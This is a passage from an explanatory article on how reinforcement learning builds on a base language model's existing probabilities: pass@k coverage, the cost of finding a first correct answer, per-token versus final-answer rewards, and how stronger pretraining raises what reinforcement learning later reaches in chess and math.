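For example, suppose a base model chooses exhaustive search 90% of the time, algebra 9.9% and induction 0.1%. Training on problems where algebra and induction work but exhaustive search doesn't would remove exhaustive search and raise induction's share to 1%. Pass@100 would rise from about 10% to 63% on a problem that only induction can solve, but the success rate per attempt would fall from 90% to zero on one that only exhaustive search can solve.

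Training can therefore widen coverage without producing a new strategy, by making a rare one common enough to appear in N attempts. The effect is largest on problems where the chance of success per attempt is close to 1/N, since a small change in that chance determines whether N attempts are likely to include a success.

The two-stage model can't show that training never produces new strategies, because it assumes that every strategy is on the list from the start. Whether a strategy counts as new also depends on how finely one divides a solution into steps. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, every operation in a 20-operation solution was familiar, but the base model had almost never put so many together correctly.

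### How likely a first success has to be

A language model normally gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so the claim that training only makes existing solutions more likely is true of any improvement. It is more useful to ask how likely a solution was before training. If a base model fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 0.3%, but it could be one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

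That difference determines whether reinforcement learning can start. If each attempt has a probability α of success, the first correct answer takes about 1/α attempts on average. If a developer makes ten passes through a problem set and samples 16 answers to each problem per pass, the model has only a 15% chance of ever solving a problem on which α stays at one in a thousand.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a related result for a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns and each question has exactly one correct answer. To reduce the error to ε on questions where the base model's chance of success is at least α, training needs a number of checked answers of about

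(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

up to logarithmic factors. Here γ measures how clearly the correct tokens stand out from the wrong ones. A base model that only guesses has α = k^(−N), where N is the length of the answer in tokens and k is the number of choices for each. With ten choices and 20 tokens, 1/α is 10^20. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also show that, in the worst case, no other way of learning from final answers avoids this exponential cost.

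A combination lock with 20 dials of ten digits presents the same difficulty if it opens only when every dial is right. If each dial clicked at the correct digit, 200 tries would be enough. A reward that checks the answer after every token works like the click, and in the simplified model the training required then grows in proportion to the answer's length. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's simulations, the success rate on questions with almost no initial chance of success stayed at zero with a reward for the final answer but rose with a reward for each token.

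Other theoretical work also finds that later training depends on how much probability the base model gives to good answers. According to Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) shows that exploration is efficient only if this probability is already high enough. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that giving good answers enough probability is both necessary and sufficient for later training to succeed, and for choosing the best of many sampled answers to work. It also shows that learning to predict the next token tends to produce such probabilities, and does so faster than it reduces prediction error.

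These results do not imply that a problem with a tiny α will remain unsolved, because learning to solve one problem can raise the chance of solving another. For example, practice on 14-operation problems helped with longer ones. AlphaZero avoids this difficulty at the start of training by playing opponents of equal strength.

### A limit that moves with the base model

If the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, a better base model should raise the limit. Shen and colleagues found that longer pretraining did so for the smallest chess models they trained. The larger models' scores had not levelled off, so to include those models they compared scores at equal amounts of reinforcement learning.

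Across four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, models with lower prediction error on human games tended to score higher on chess puzzles after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between error and score strengthened from −0.93 to −0.99 with more reinforcement learning. Differences between base models therefore persisted after reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more games also tended to improve faster.

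The pattern held for mathematics in text. Shen and colleagues saved 14 versions of a 1B language model at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, then gave each the same further training. Over the range of reinforcement-learning compute tested, the versions with more pretraining reached higher scores and improved more with each tenfold increase in compute. The runs did not measure where the scores would level off.

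The best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning can depend on the total budget. For the 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% of total compute at small budgets to 32% at large ones. A weak base model gained too little from reinforcement learning to justify starting it early, but once the model was strong enough, further pretraining helped less.

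In chess, Shen and colleagues could also estimate the probability of every legal move, instead of waiting for a rare one to appear. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. This fits their finding that larger models' pass@16 stayed nearly flat while their pass rates rose. A move with a 4% chance would appear at least once in 16 attempts about half the time, so raising its rank is weak evidence that training added something new.

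A plateau also doesn't show that a model has exhausted what its base model makes possible. Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted plateau of the same starting model by changing only the numerical precision. Yue and colleagues found that a 7B model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions had consistently higher coverage than its base model, while a version trained by reinforcement learning did not. So the network was large enough to learn more, which suggests a recipe ceiling. DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned by reinforcement learning, starting from a much larger base model, so imitation let the smaller network learn from solutions it might never have found alone.

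A developer can also improve the starting point with more training between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues used part of a fixed compute budget for further next-token training on problems near the edge of the model's ability, which improved results on the hardest problems by 10.8% over reinforcement learning alone.
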